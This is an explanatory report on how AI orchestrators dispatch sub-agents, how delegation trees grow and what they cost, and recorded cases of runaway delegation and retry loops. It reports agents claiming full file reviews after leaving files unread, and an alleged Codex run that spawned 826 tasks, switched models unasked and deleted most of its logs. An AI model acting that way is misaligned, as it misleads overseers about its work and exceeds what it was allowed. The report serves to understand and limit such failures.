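# Limits on sub-agent dispatch in multi-agent AI systems, and the risk of runaway delegation

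## How an orchestrator starts and uses sub-agents

In sub-agent dispatch, one AI agent starts another, gives it part of a task and later receives its report. The agent that splits the task and combines the reports is the orchestrator, and the agents it starts are its sub-agents. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI) and Cursor among the mainstream products that support this. In some products, a sub-agent can start its own sub-agents.

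Every extra agent costs money and takes actions, so developers limit how many agents a run may start, how many layers of agents it may have, and how much they may spend in total. These limits guard against runaway delegation, which is dispatching that continues or widens beyond what the task needs and that nothing inside the run stops. How the limits work depends on how one agent starts another.

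### The agent and its loop

A large language model takes in and produces text in units called tokens, each typically a word or part of a word. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An agent is a model with tools, for actions such as reading a file or running a command, and a harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to the tools.

The harness sends the model the task and a list of the available tools. The model responds with text, which can include a tool call, a structured request to do something such as read a file. The harness carries out or refuses the request, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. A turn is one model response and the tool calls it contains. Turns repeat until the model responds without calling a tool or the harness ends the run.

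On each turn, the model can use only what fits in its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. Ding and colleagues, for example, gave each agent in their experiments a window of about 128,000 tokens. The window fills during the work because the harness keeps adding results.

Suppose a developer asks a single agent to review the twelve source files of a payments service for security flaws. If it reads them one after another, by the twelfth file its context holds the other eleven, along with every search result and abandoned idea. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, this build-up slows responses and raises the token bill.

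### One dispatch, step by step

The model delegates in the same way, by calling a tool on its list that starts another agent. This tool is called `Agent` in Claude Code, `spawn_agent` in Codex and `spawn_subagent` in Grok Build (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*).

In the payments review, the orchestrator might list the directory and then respond with four calls to this tool, one for every three files. The model writes a task message for each call. For example, it could name the three files, tell the sub-agent to look for missing permission checks and unsafe database queries without editing anything, and request a list of problems with line numbers.

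The harness receives the call first and can reject it. In Claude Code, a dispatch fails if too many sub-agents are already running, and the model gets an error message instead of a report, with an instruction not to retry. A limit enforced by the harness holds whatever the model tries to do.

If the harness accepts the call, it opens a fresh context for the sub-agent. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the reference page for Claude Code, lists what normally goes into it: the sub-agent's own standing instructions, the task message, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. The earlier conversation stays out, and so do the files that the orchestrator has already read. If the developer mentioned an hour ago that one of the twelve files is due for deletion, the sub-agent learns this only if the orchestrator puts it in the task message. (Claude Code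 also has "forks", sub-agents that start with a copy of the whole conversation.)

The sub-agent now works through its own turns in an ordinary agent loop, reading files and running searches until it has an answer. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that a sub-agent in the coding tool OpenCode is a child session running the same loop as its parent. The sub-agent returns only its final text, so the orchestrator's context grows by a short report rather than by the contents of three files.

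The drawback of that saving is that the orchestrator sees only the report, not the work behind it. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models file-review tasks much like this one and compared each final response with the record of what the agent had done. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the response either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. These were final responses to a user, some from runs that had used sub-agents, rather than sub-agents' reports to an orchestrator. But the same kinds of model write those reports, and the orchestrator can check them only by opening the files itself or having another agent do so.

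An orchestrator can start many sub-agents in a single turn. Ding and colleagues use the word "wave" for a group of sub-agents that run at the same time, and a run may contain no waves, one or several. Some products make large waves easy to start. Codex has an experimental tool that takes a spreadsheet and starts one sub-agent per row, so a sheet listing the twelve files would produce twelve reviewers from one tool call. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, each of these sub-agents must report exactly once, and Codex marks a row with an error if its sub-agent ends without a result.

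Codex also lets the model decide most of what happens after a sub-agent starts. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another source-code study, lists separate tools for sending a sub-agent further input, resuming it, waiting for it and closing it.

### Reasons to delegate

A clean context is useful even when nothing runs in parallel. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) let single agents work on large programming tasks for many hours and saw them end up making small edits to the same code with little improvement. They then passed the half-finished code to a series of new sessions, each starting with an empty conversation as a sub-agent does. In every comparison, the new sessions made faster early progress than the resumed conversation. An empty context also helps with checking, because a reviewer that never saw the reasoning behind a piece of code does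 not start from the same assumptions.

The more obvious reason to use sub-agents is that they can work in parallel. Four reviewers with three files each could finish in roughly the time one of them needs, provided that no reviewer depends on another's findings. In practice, parallel work often doesn't save time, as a later section describes.

Delegation also lets the developer choose the tools and model for each sub-agent's task. A sub-agent that only reviews code doesn't need tools for changing it, and in Claude Code a short definition file can restrict it to reading and searching. One of OpenAI's example configurations uses a fast model in read-only mode to map the code and a stronger model, at a high reasoning setting, to judge whether the code is correct. In the payments review, a cheap model could find every place where the code accesses the database, and an expensive one could examine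 only those places.

Delegation also adds overhead, because a new sub-agent spends tokens gathering context that the orchestrator may already have. Anthropic advises against delegating small tasks or steps that each need the full output of the previous one, and against having several agents edit the same file. Its rule of thumb is to consider sub-agents when a task means exploring ten or more files or has three or more independent parts. The payments review meets the first condition, but the rule doesn't cover how many sub-agents to use.

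### Waiting, background work and nesting

After dispatching a sub-agent, the orchestrator can either wait for its report before taking another turn or keep working while the sub-agent runs in the background. Claude Code runs sub-agents in the background by default when the main conversation starts them, and their results arrive later as notifications.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how three products use sub-agents. In Codex, the main agent gets control back as soon as it has started a sub-agent, and results reach it one at a time. Kimi Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a "swarm" mode in which the main agent waits for the whole batch to finish.

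In one of their recorded runs, the main agent ran out of time while waiting for its sub-agents. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line tool for processing biological sequences. At 17.5 minutes, the main agent divided 22 of the tool's commands among 20 sub-agents, which all started within 11 seconds. It then waited, assuming that a sub-agent could run for up to two hours. Two sub-agents had reported by minute 27. The deadline cut off the other 18, and the main agent never took another action. The program it left passed 92 of 440 tests.

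Running sub-agents in the background avoids that problem, but it lets the orchestrator dispatch more while earlier ones are still running, which it cannot do if it waits for each wave to finish. The number running at once therefore depends on how often it dispatches as well as on how many it starts each time.

So far every sub-agent has reported directly to the orchestrator, in a single layer. Delegation is nested when sub-agents also dispatch sub-agents. Anthropic's example is a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds. If four reviewers in the payments case find five problems each, they start 20 verifiers, which brings the total to 24 sub-agents. No agent chose that total, because the orchestratorasked only for four reviewers and each reviewer started only its own five verifiers. The orchestrator, its sub-agents and all their descendants form a delegation tree,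 and an agent's depth is the number of dispatches between it and the orchestrator. The reviewers are at depth one and the verifiers at depth two.

Products differ in whether they let sub-agents start their own sub-agents by default. Claude Code allows this to a limited depth, while OpenCode disables it unless a user enables it for a particular agent. OpenAI's documentation for Codex recommends a single layer of sub-agents for most purposes and warns that a higher setting "can turn broad delegation instructions into repeated fan-out". Fan-out is the number of sub-agents that one agent starts.

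A nested sub-agent in Claude Code normally reports to the agent that started it, which waits for it to finish. Under some settings for automated runs, the parent agent does not wait, and the nested sub-agent runs in the background. It can then outlast its parent and report to the main conversation instead.

### How common delegation is, and who chooses the number

Using OpenAI's own usage data, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and that over 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point in a week. Inside OpenAI, 28.6% of users reached five or more, while about two thirds of outside users never had two agents running together. The study counted overlapping turns in separate threads, where a turn means everything Codex does in response to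 one user message. People open those threads themselves, so the figures describe how many agents a person supervises in parallel, not how many sub-agents an agent starts.

Figures specifically on sub-agents come mostly from experiments, and they vary widely between models. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes questions about large codebases, a task well suited to delegation. Claude Opus 4.6 started at least one sub-agent in 96.5% of its attempts, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had a delegation tool, did so in 1.1%. In the file-review tasks of Smyth and colleagues, where the instructions neither required nor prohibited delegation, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44. In the same harness, Claude Opus 5 appears not to delegate unless asked.

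The number of sub-agents also varies with the task. Li and colleagues ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 programming tasks and counted an average of 6.7 sub-agents on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones. On the hard tasks of LoopsBench, a benchmark of long software projects, Claude Code started about 134 sub-agents per task and Kimi Code 67. Codex's peak number of sub-agents running at once averaged no more than three in any group of tasks.

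Older multi-agent systems left much less room for such differences. Their designers often fixed the number of agents, their roles and the order of work in advance, according to Li and colleagues. In current products, the model makes those choices during the task. When Lyu and colleagues switched on delegation in Codex, they added a sentence to the task that included the words "you decide how many to start".

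The developer with twelve files to review is in the same position. The request might lead to no sub-agents, four, or twelve reviewers with many verifiers under them, depending on the model, the product and what the first few files contain. Nobody knows the number when the run begins, and unless someone has set a limit beforehand, only the model's own judgement restricts it.

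## How fast a delegation tree grows and what it costs

The payments review reached 24 sub-agents with only two layers, because four reviewers each had five verifiers. A third layer could have taken the total past a hundred. How quickly a tree grows depends on how many sub-agents each agent starts and how many layers the harness permits.

### When every agent starts the same number

Suppose every agent has the same fan-out, b, down to a depth of d. The first agent starts b sub-agents, each of those starts b more, which makes b² at depth two, and so on. The number of sub-agents in the whole tree is

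b + b² + … + bᵈ

A delegation tree with a fan-out of five and a depth of five has 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents, four fifths of them in the last layer.

These numbers are the defaults in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. Its documentation page *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists a default depth limit of five and a default limit of five active sub-agents per agent. The second limit applies to each agent separately, so the settings allow all 3,905 sub-agents to be active at once. The total over a run can be higher, because an agent may replace each sub-agent that finishes.

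A small fan-out also produces a large tree if there are enough layers. If each agent starts two others, the twelfth layer alone has 2¹², or 4,096, agents. A fan-out of four reaches the same number in six layers, and that figure appears in a table in an anonymous incident report, agentops-tools' *Sub-agent calls parent agent in a recursion bomb* (2026).

Removing a layer usually shrinks a tree more than lowering the fan-out by one. In the tree of 3,905 sub-agents, lowering the fan-out from five to four leaves 1,364, while lowering the depth from five to four leaves 780. Claude Code's default depth limit is three, according to Anthropic, and one of OpenAI's example configurations for Codex sets the limit to one. At a depth of one, the tree contains only the sub-agents that the orchestrator itself starts.

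### What a per-turn cap leaves open

One way to restrict fan-out is a per-turn dispatch cap, which limits how many sub-agents an agent may start in a single turn. But an agent usually takes many turns, so with a cap of k per turn and a limit of T turns, its fan-out can reach k × T.

An agent capped at three sub-agents per turn can still start 30 over ten turns, or 27 if it needs its last turn to write a report. The table shows how many sub-agents this cap allows at each depth limit, alongside the totals for trees with a fan-out of two and five.

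| Depth limit | Fan-out 2 | Fan-out 5 | Fan-out 30 (three per turn, ten turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 6 | 30 | 930 |
| 3 | 14 | 155 | 27,930 |
| 4 | 30 | 780 | 837,930 |

A cap of three sub-agents per turn also needs a turn limit and a depth limit. Otherwise, a single agent can start three more sub-agents every turn for as long as it runs, and sub-agents can keep adding layers to the tree by starting their own.

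Delegation can continue forever even if each agent may dispatch only one sub-agent per turn. *LCM* (2026), a paper on managing what agents keep in their context, describes an agent that hands its entire task to a sub-agent with an identical prompt, which then does the same, creating an endless chain of agents that never do any of the work. A depth limit stops this chain, but a turn limit doesn't, because each agent needs only one turn to pass the task on.

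### When the number varies from agent to agent

The formula for a uniform tree gives the worst case under a set of limits. Most trees stay far below it because many agents start no sub-agents. For example, one reviewer may find nothing worth verifying while another finds a dozen problems.

Mathematicians describe this kind of growth with a branching process. In the definition from Durham University lecture notes, one ancestor has a random number of offspring. Each of them independently has a random number of its own, with the same probabilities, and this continues until a generation has none. In a delegation tree, an agent's offspring are the sub-agents it starts.

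Let m be the average number that each agent starts. On average, there are then m agents in the first layer, m² in the second and mⁿ in layer n. If m is below 1, the layers shrink, and the expected size of the tree, counting the first agent, is

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

This comes to 5 agents at m = 0.8, 20 at m = 0.95 and 100 at m = 0.99. When m is close to 1, a small change in how readily agents delegate greatly changes the size of the tree.

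Above 1, the tree may never end. Suppose that an agent splits its task between two sub-agents 60% of the time and otherwise does the work itself, so m is 1.2. Let q be the probability that the tree eventually ends. It ends if the first agent does the work itself, or if it delegates and both of the smaller trees below it end, so

q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the theory shows that the smaller one is the probability that a tree stops growing on its own. So a third of these trees would grow forever without outside intervention.

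If agents dispatch fewer than one sub-agent each on average, the tree is guaranteed to end, but it can still grow large. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) applies branching processes to trees of AI agents and warns that an actual tree may be much larger than its expected size. For example, if the number of sub-agents per agent follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of independent events, with an average of m = 0.95, then 39% of trees consist of the first agent alone. The average tree still has 20 agents, with a standard deviation of about 87. A developer who tries a few runs will probably see small trees and could easily miss the rare huge one.

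Wang's main concern is agents that may take irreversible actions, such as deploying code. If each of these agents starts four sub-agents on average and a fifth of those receive the same authority, each authorized agent creates an average of 0.8 more, even though the tree as a whole is growing fast. The expected total number of authorized agents is then five. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in the tree is about 0.5%. When that average is above 1, making each agent safer helps much less. In a tree that never ends, some agent eventually causes a disaster, however small the chance per agent.

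### Retries and shared mistakes

Retries raise m, and a failure rate that looks tolerable in one agent can be enough to raise it to 1 or higher. Suppose 20% of sub-agents fail and the parent starts one replacement for each failure. Each task then takes 1.2 dispatches on average. If m was 0.8 before, it is now 0.96, and the expected tree grows from 5 agents to 25. If the parent instead retries until a sub-agent succeeds, each task takes 1.25 dispatches on average, m reaches exactly 1, and the expected size becomes infinite. Both calculations assume that failed sub-agents start as many sub-agents as successful ones do.

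The branching process also assumes that agents decide independently, which is often wrong. Sub-agents commonly run on the same model, load the same project instructions and work on the same code. If one of them interprets an ambiguous instruction as a reason to delegate, the others probably will too. Wang calls independence a stylised assumption and shows how a single shared defect can set a minimum level of risk that remains even if each agent is made safer.

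The same problem affects the size of the tree. If m is 0.5 in 95% of runs, but something in the project files raises it to 1.5 in the other 5%, the average is 0.55, which suggests a tree of about two agents. But in that 5% of runs, the tree may never stop growing.

Agents deeper in the tree may also delegate less, which slows growth. When a task is split well, each sub-agent gets a smaller task than its parent had, so it has less reason to delegate. The Durham notes cover this case, in which the expected size of a layer is the product of the average number of sub-agents started per agent in each layer above it. If the orchestrator starts four sub-agents, each of those starts one on average, and each agent in the next layer starts a quarter on average, the expected layer sizes are 4, 4 and 1. A depth limit sets the average to zero at a chosen layer, which ends the tree there however many sub-agents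 the agents above it start.

### A concurrency cap limits the rate

A concurrency cap limits how many sub-agents may run at the same time. Claude Code's default cap is 20 per session, and Anthropic states that the total number of sub-agents over a session has no limit.

When a sub-agent finishes, its slot becomes free for another. If each task takes five minutes, a slot can serve 12 sub-agents an hour, so 20 slots allow 240 starts an hour, or 1,920 over an eight-hour night. With one-minute tasks, the same 20 slots allow 1,200 starts an hour. In general, the maximum start rate is the number of slots divided by the average task duration.

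The cap still gives a person a reasonable chance to notice a runaway tree, because 3,905 five-minute tasks would need more than 16 hours to get through 20 slots. But this only works if the whole tree shares those slots. In OpenClaw, each agent that starts sub-agents has its own limit of eight running at once, so every new orchestrator adds capacity, and the number of starts per hour can rise as the tree grows.

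### What one agent costs

The cost of a delegation tree depends on how many agents it has and how long each one runs. The harness resends an agent's whole history on every turn, so the same tokens are billed repeatedly.

Let S be the number of tokens in the agent's start-up context, including its instructions, tool descriptions and task message. Let g be the number of tokens that each turn adds, counting both the model's response and the tool results. On the first turn, the model reads S tokens, on the second S + g, on the third S + 2g. Over T turns, the total input is

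T × S + g × T(T − 1)/2

The last term grows with the square of the number of turns. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of the demands agents place on the computers running the models, describes the same quadratic growth in Codex and other agents that work in a loop.

For example, a reviewer might start with a context of 10,000 tokens and run for 20 turns, each adding 2,000 tokens, of which 500 are the model's own output. Its input totals 580,000 tokens (200,000 from resending the start-up context and 380,000 from resending the added tokens), although its history never exceeds 50,000. At $3 per million input tokens, the example price in *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026), this costs $1.74. Output tokens cost more because the model generates them one at a time. At an assumed $15 per million, the reviewer's 10,000 output tokens add $0.15, for a total of $1.89.

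### What prompt caching changes

Prompt caching usually makes the bill much lower. The provider keeps the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. This works well for agents because each turn normally adds to the end of the history and leaves the rest unchanged. Cached input costs roughly a tenth of the standard price, according to *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of how agent developers misuse caching.

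Some providers charge extra for storing text in the cache. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) divides an agent's bill into uncached input, output, cache writes and cache reads, each priced separately. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) prices cache writes at 1.25 times the normal input price and cache reads at 0.1 times.

At those rates, the reviewer writes each of its 48,000 distinct input tokens to the cache once, for $0.18, and reads 532,000 tokens from it, for $0.16. Including output, the total cost falls by 74%, from $1.89 to $0.49. This is within the 41–80% range of savings that *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured in over 500 web research sessions by agents using models from three providers.

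Caching reduces the quadratic term but does not remove it, because re-reading cached tokens still costs a little. Kumar and Pandey recalculated the cost of 600 recorded runs by coding agents, with a median length of 60 to 134 turns depending on the setup. In their simulation, 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache, and ignoring this would have overstated the cost about sevenfold. Cost grew with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, so doubling the turns multiplied the cost by about 2.3. The collection excluded runs that had reached their turn limit, so it provides little evidence about agents that fail to stop.

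The savings also depend on the history staying the same and the cache lasting. One agent in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* kept only its last ten screenshots, so from the tenth step on, the images changed with every request and caching stopped helping. Providers also delete cached text after a while, so an orchestrator that waits too long for its sub-agents may have to pay to process its whole history again. For 100,000 tokens, that would cost about $0.38 at the cache-write price, compared with $0.03 for a cache read.

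### What a tree costs

The same formula gives the cost of the payments review. Suppose the four reviewers run for 20 turns each and the 20 verifiers, which have less to do, run for five each. The other numbers stay the same, and the figures exclude the orchestrator's own cost. For comparison, the last row shows the cost of one agent doing all four reviewers' work in a single 80-turn conversation, assuming its context window is large enough.

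| | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 580,000 | $1.89 | $0.49 |
| One verifier | 70,000 | $0.25 | $0.12 |
| Four reviewers and 20 verifiers | 3,720,000 | $12.51 | $4.37 |
| One agent doing all four reviews | 7,120,000 | $21.96 | $3.32 |

With caching, the verifiers account for more than half of the tree's cost, although each one is cheap. Caching cuts a verifier's cost by about half, compared with three quarters for a reviewer, because storing a start-up context costs money and a short-lived agent re-reads it only a few times. Storing the start-up contexts of all 24 sub-agents costs $0.90. Sub-agents of the same kind could share some of this cost if their prompts begin with identical text.

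Delegation can also save money. Without the verifiers, the four reviewers cost $1.96 with caching, compared with $3.32 for the single agent, because none of them re-reads what the others found. The saving holds only if the sub-agents don't need many extra turns to rediscover information the orchestrator already had.

A fork in Claude Code avoids that rediscovery by starting with the whole conversation. Its first request reuses the parent's cache, which Anthropic says makes it cheaper than a fresh sub-agent for tasks that need the same context. But the fork re-reads the full history on every turn. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, that costs $0.60 over 20 turns, more than the total cost of one fresh reviewer.

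None of these savings offsets unchecked growth. At $0.49 per agent, the tree of 3,905 sub-agents costs about $1,900. At the same price per agent, running five-minute tasks in twenty slots costs nearly $120 an hour.

### Fork bombs and process limits

Operating systems have long faced a similar problem. In Unix-like systems, a running program is called a process, and it can copy itself using `fork`. A fork bomb is a program that does this in an endless loop. Every copy runs the same loop, so the number of processes doubles each round and would pass a million after 20 rounds. The computer slows down or crashes long before that. In *Quine* (2026), an experimental system, agents are themselves ordinary processes and start sub-agents with `fork`.

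Linux man-pages' *getrlimit(2)* describes a limit on how many processes a user may have at one time, which helps against fork bombs. Once the user reaches it, `fork` fails with an error. The limit doesn't apply to root, the administrator account, so it won't stop a fork bomb running as root.

The other limit covers a group of processes and all the groups below it. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller*, a parent group has a limit of two processes, and a user moves a process into a child group with no limit of its own. Starting another process still fails, because the parent's limit also applies to everything beneath it. A limit on a delegation tree must likewise apply to all the agents in the tree if it is to hold as the tree grows. OpenClaw's limit does not, because each agent has a separate allowance.

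Both Linux limits are concurrency caps, since they count only processes that currently exist. That is mostly enough for a fork bomb. It can use up the machine's memory or processor time, but both become available again when the processes end. After a sub-agent finishes, however, the provider still bills for its tokens, and any emails it sent or files it deleted stay sent or deleted. A tree that never has more than 20 agents running can still spend over $900 in a night.

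## How delegation gets out of hand, with the recorded cases

Depth and fan-out settings show how large a delegation tree could get, but only records of actual runs can show whether trees get that large and what triggers their growth. These records come from bug trackers, user forums and news articles, and their quality varies widely. Some operators have published their own token counts, but the largest bill, an estimated $78,000, comes from a news article that doesn't name the user.

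### A catalogue of 63 budget overruns

The most systematic evidence comes from *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), in which an independent researcher collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 of AI agents using more money or tokens than their users intended. Khan started from projects on GitHub, where many developers share code and record bugs. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks, and either offered a setting for limiting cost or had a bug report about runaway spending. Khan then searched the bug reports of 21 projects for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, Khan kept 110 that gave a loss, explained a mechanism or included an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers.

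Only 63 of those 110 reports are confirmed overruns. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken. Fourteen are requests for such a control, and five are borderline. Khan also sorted all 110 by cause.

| Cause | Reports | Projects affected | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | An agent repeats a step that keeps failing |
| Cost reporting | 22 | 9 | Token counts or prices are missing or wrong |
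| Growing context | 13 | 7 | The text sent to the model keeps getting longer |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 | Stored data drives up the cost |
| No budget control | 12 | 6 | The software has no working overall spending limit |
| Delegation | 11 | 6 | Costs arise when agents pass work to each other |
| Ignored settings | 6 | 3 | Options meant for the model provider have no effect |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 | Non-text input inflates the token count |

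These counts are rough. A second person sorted the reports without seeing Khan's choices, and the two agreed only moderately on the causes (Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed much better, at 0.837, on whether to class a report as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's explanation of the behaviour.

Delegation accounts for 11 of the 110 reports, or 10%. The counts by cause also include feature requests and maintainers' comments, so this doesn't mean that delegation caused 11 of the 63 confirmed overruns.

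The delegation label covers several different problems. Khan associates it with a race in which several sub-agents check a shared budget at the same moment, all find enough money left, and together overspend. But some entries in the accompanying dataset, *token budgets catalog* (Khan, 2026), look quite different. One is a 2023 report that the execution loop got stuck in CrewAI, a framework for building groups of agents. Another concerns Codex sub-agents that kept their slots after finishing work. The user counted 24 starts and 14 closures over nine rounds, and from the fourth round on, Codex blocked every new start. A maintainer closed that report, calling the behaviour intended. This case is close to the opposite of runaway delegation, since the limit stopped the user from delegating at all.

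The catalogue also has a selection bias, which Khan acknowledges. It includes projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so it shows that overruns happen in many independently built systems but not how often. It covers only public reports in English and leaves out closed products such as Cursor. The listed search terms include "recursion" but nothing about sub-agents or delegation, so 11 may well be an undercount. Only 15 of the 110 reports come from 2026, and the collection stops in April, before much of the growth in agent use that OpenAI measured that year.

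To test how much the choice of projects mattered, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for complaints about budgets and read 186 of their bug reports. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one report that qualified. But Khan was the only person to classify these reports, often from just the title and first comment. The result also doesn't show how often runs go wrong, because a project with one bad run in a million would count the same as a project with one in ten.

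Most of the reported losses are small. In the largest, a user of Danswer, an open-source assistant for searching company documents, spent about €2,000 in a few days. That one report accounts for most of the money in the catalogue. Khan found no case in which developers prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, but a collection of reported failures would be unlikely to include one.

### One agent in a loop

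Many stories about runaway agents involve no delegation. A single agent repeats a step, and the bill grows with time because nothing ends the run. The OpenClaw entry in *token budgets catalog*, which Khan also files under delegation, records one session that made 123 calls to Anthropic's Opus model in 16 minutes. The session cost $4.85, and the project declined to fix the problem. At that rate, an eight-hour night would cost about $145, which is a nuisance for most companies but far less than the cost of a large tree of sub-agents.

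Single agents can run up much larger bills when they call paid services. tianpan.co's *AI Agent Cost Explosions and How We Fixed Them with Quota Governance* is a first-person account of an agent that kept calling an outside service until the service's own rate limit slowed it down. The invoice came to $47,312.40. The author doesn't name the company or the service, so the story is hard to check. A report by Google Cloud and Mandiant describes a single ledger agent that made 15,000 calls at a cost of about $50,000.

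Which limit would have helped depends on whether agents were multiplying. A cap on dispatches or depth does not stop a single agent that keeps calling the same tool, but a turn limit does, as does a spending limit that includes the service the agent is calling. In tianpan.co's story, the charge came from the outside service, so a budget that counted only model tokens would not have included it.

### A broad instruction that widens the task

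Delegation can get out of hand without any bug if the instruction doesn't say where the work ends. Suppose the developer with the payments service asks the orchestrator to "make sure this is ready for release" instead of asking it to review twelve files. The orchestrator has to decide what that includes. It might list the code, the login system, the database and the documentation, and start a sub-agent for each. The login sub-agent then reports that the password reset page lacks tests and that the email service behind it uses an outdated library.

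Both findings are true and relate to readiness, so the orchestrator starts two more sub-agents. Each step looks reasonable given the one before it, and the instruction doesn't exclude the email service. The sub-agent assigned to that service may have seen only the orchestrator's task message, not the original instruction.

The list of jobs now behaves like a branching process. If each finished job leads to 0.9 new ones on average, ten initial jobs lead to an average total of 100, including the first ten, before the list runs out. If each leads to more than one on average, the list may never run out. This can happen even in a product where sub-agents can't start their own sub-agents. A depth limit doesn't help there, because the orchestrator starts every job itself and the tree stays one layer deep.

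Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, describes an extreme case of runaway delegation. On 10 July 2026, a user asked Codex to validate the interface of one module in a product. Codex, running in a test version of the software, created 826 child tasks and switched to a more capable model without asking. The work spread from the interface to the backend, login, usage metering, security audits and release preparation. The user had set no spending limit, and the estimated cost was $78,000.

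The evidence for this case is weak. Cross's article appeared on the news site Auton AI News more than two months after the run. It doesn't name the user, and searches turned up no first-hand report from them. According to Cross, the agent deleted most of its logs. About 2,550 older threads survived on the user's computer, but they contain only metadata, so even someone with access to the machine could reconstruct little of what happened.

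One group of 104 tasks supposedly logged 147.9 billion tokens, or 1.4 billion per task. At $3 per million input tokens, that group alone would cost about $444,000, nearly six times the estimate for the whole run. At a cached price of $0.30, it would cost about $44,000. The estimate can therefore be right only if almost all the tokens came from the cache, the model's prices were much lower, or the local counters counted some tokens more than once. The run may have happened much as Cross describes, but without an invoice, a log or a named witness, the account can't support any conclusion about how delegation fails.

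OpenAI warns that broad delegation instructions can turn into repeated fan-out. This is better evidence of the problem than any one user's report because the company can see far more runs, although it gives no figures with the warning.

### Sub-agents that can start sub-agents

The number of agents can grow fastest when sub-agents also have the dispatch tool. If the project's standing instructions include advice to delegate independent parts of a task, every agent that reads them gets that advice, including a sub-agent whose task is already small. That sub-agent can't tell from its own context that 50 others are following the same advice.

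Copying the parent's conversation into a sub-agent makes this worse. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a Codex user reports that sub-agents start with everything in the parent's context. Such a sub-agent reads the original request for the whole job and the parent's plan for dividing it up. It has to work out from the last message that it should do only one part.

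The forum post includes a configuration meant to prevent this. It discourages copying the full history to sub-agents and keeps them from inheriting "Ultra", a setting that the user associates with orchestration. It also tells the model not to start sub-agents unless a task has at least two independent parts. The user wrote these rules as instructions because Codex had no fixed setting for how much history a sub-agent receives by default, so they work only if the model follows them.

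Recursive delegation, in which sub-agents start more sub-agents, has a clear mechanism but no well-documented incident. The LCM paper describes an endless chain, where each agent passes its whole task to the next, as something that could happen. The agentops-tools report of a "recursion bomb" is anonymous. Searches found no case in which a named operator used logs to show runaway recursion. This may be because many products disable nesting or limit its depth, which would make such cases rare even if models often tried to delegate this way.

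### Retries after a failure

A retry helps only when the failure was temporary, such as a dropped connection. If a sub-agent fails because its file is too large to read, a replacement given the same file will fail too. But the orchestrator receives an error message and still has an unfinished task, so starting another sub-agent is an obvious response.

Retries at different levels also multiply. Suppose the harness tries each request to the model three times before giving up, a sub-agent tries a failed step three times, and the orchestrator tries a failed sub-agent three times. A request that can never succeed then goes out 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times. With five attempts at each level, the total is 125, even though each limit looks modest to the person who set it.

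Retry loops are the largest group in the catalogue, with 27 of the 110 reports, mostly in systems where one agent works alone. A user of the coding tool Aider reported spending $83 in one day after repeated retries at a rate limit, the model provider's cap on requests or tokens per minute. Another user reported that a message grew from 114,000 tokens to 915,000 after retries. The maintainer treated this as a problem with how Aider displayed the numbers, so the actual loss may have been smaller than $83. The report was closed without a fix.

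A better-documented loop happened in Claude Code. When an agent's context window is nearly full, the harness can replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction. In 2025, users reported that compaction sometimes left only 4–6% of the window free, so the window filled up within a few turns and the harness compacted again. Each round used tokens but made little progress on the task. One user spent $235 in four days. Anthropic fixed the problem in that report within two days, but a similar report from two months earlier was closed without a fix, and users filed at least ten more with the same symptoms.

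A later case involved sub-agents, although they may not have caused the failure. In *GPT-5.6*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a Codex user gives a first-hand account of a session on 29 July 2026 that made 25,000 calls and restarted 76 times without producing a result. The user regularly ran many sub-agents and had completed larger jobs earlier that month. The user's own diagnosis, based on logs on the computer, was that the Codex application was stuck in a loop of restarting and compacting. Logging out didn't end the loop, because the same sessions resumed when the user reopened them.

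OpenAI has confirmed one case in which Codex itself created too much work, according to *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. On 25 June 2026, developers complained that a single message could use up their entire five-hour allowance. The head of the Codex product first suspected a mistake in the abuse-detection system. On 30 June, he reported that several faults had combined. Codex was running automatic code reviews too often, splitting tasks in a way that created extra subtasks, and retrying failed prompts in the background. OpenAI reversed the changes responsible and restored users' allowances.

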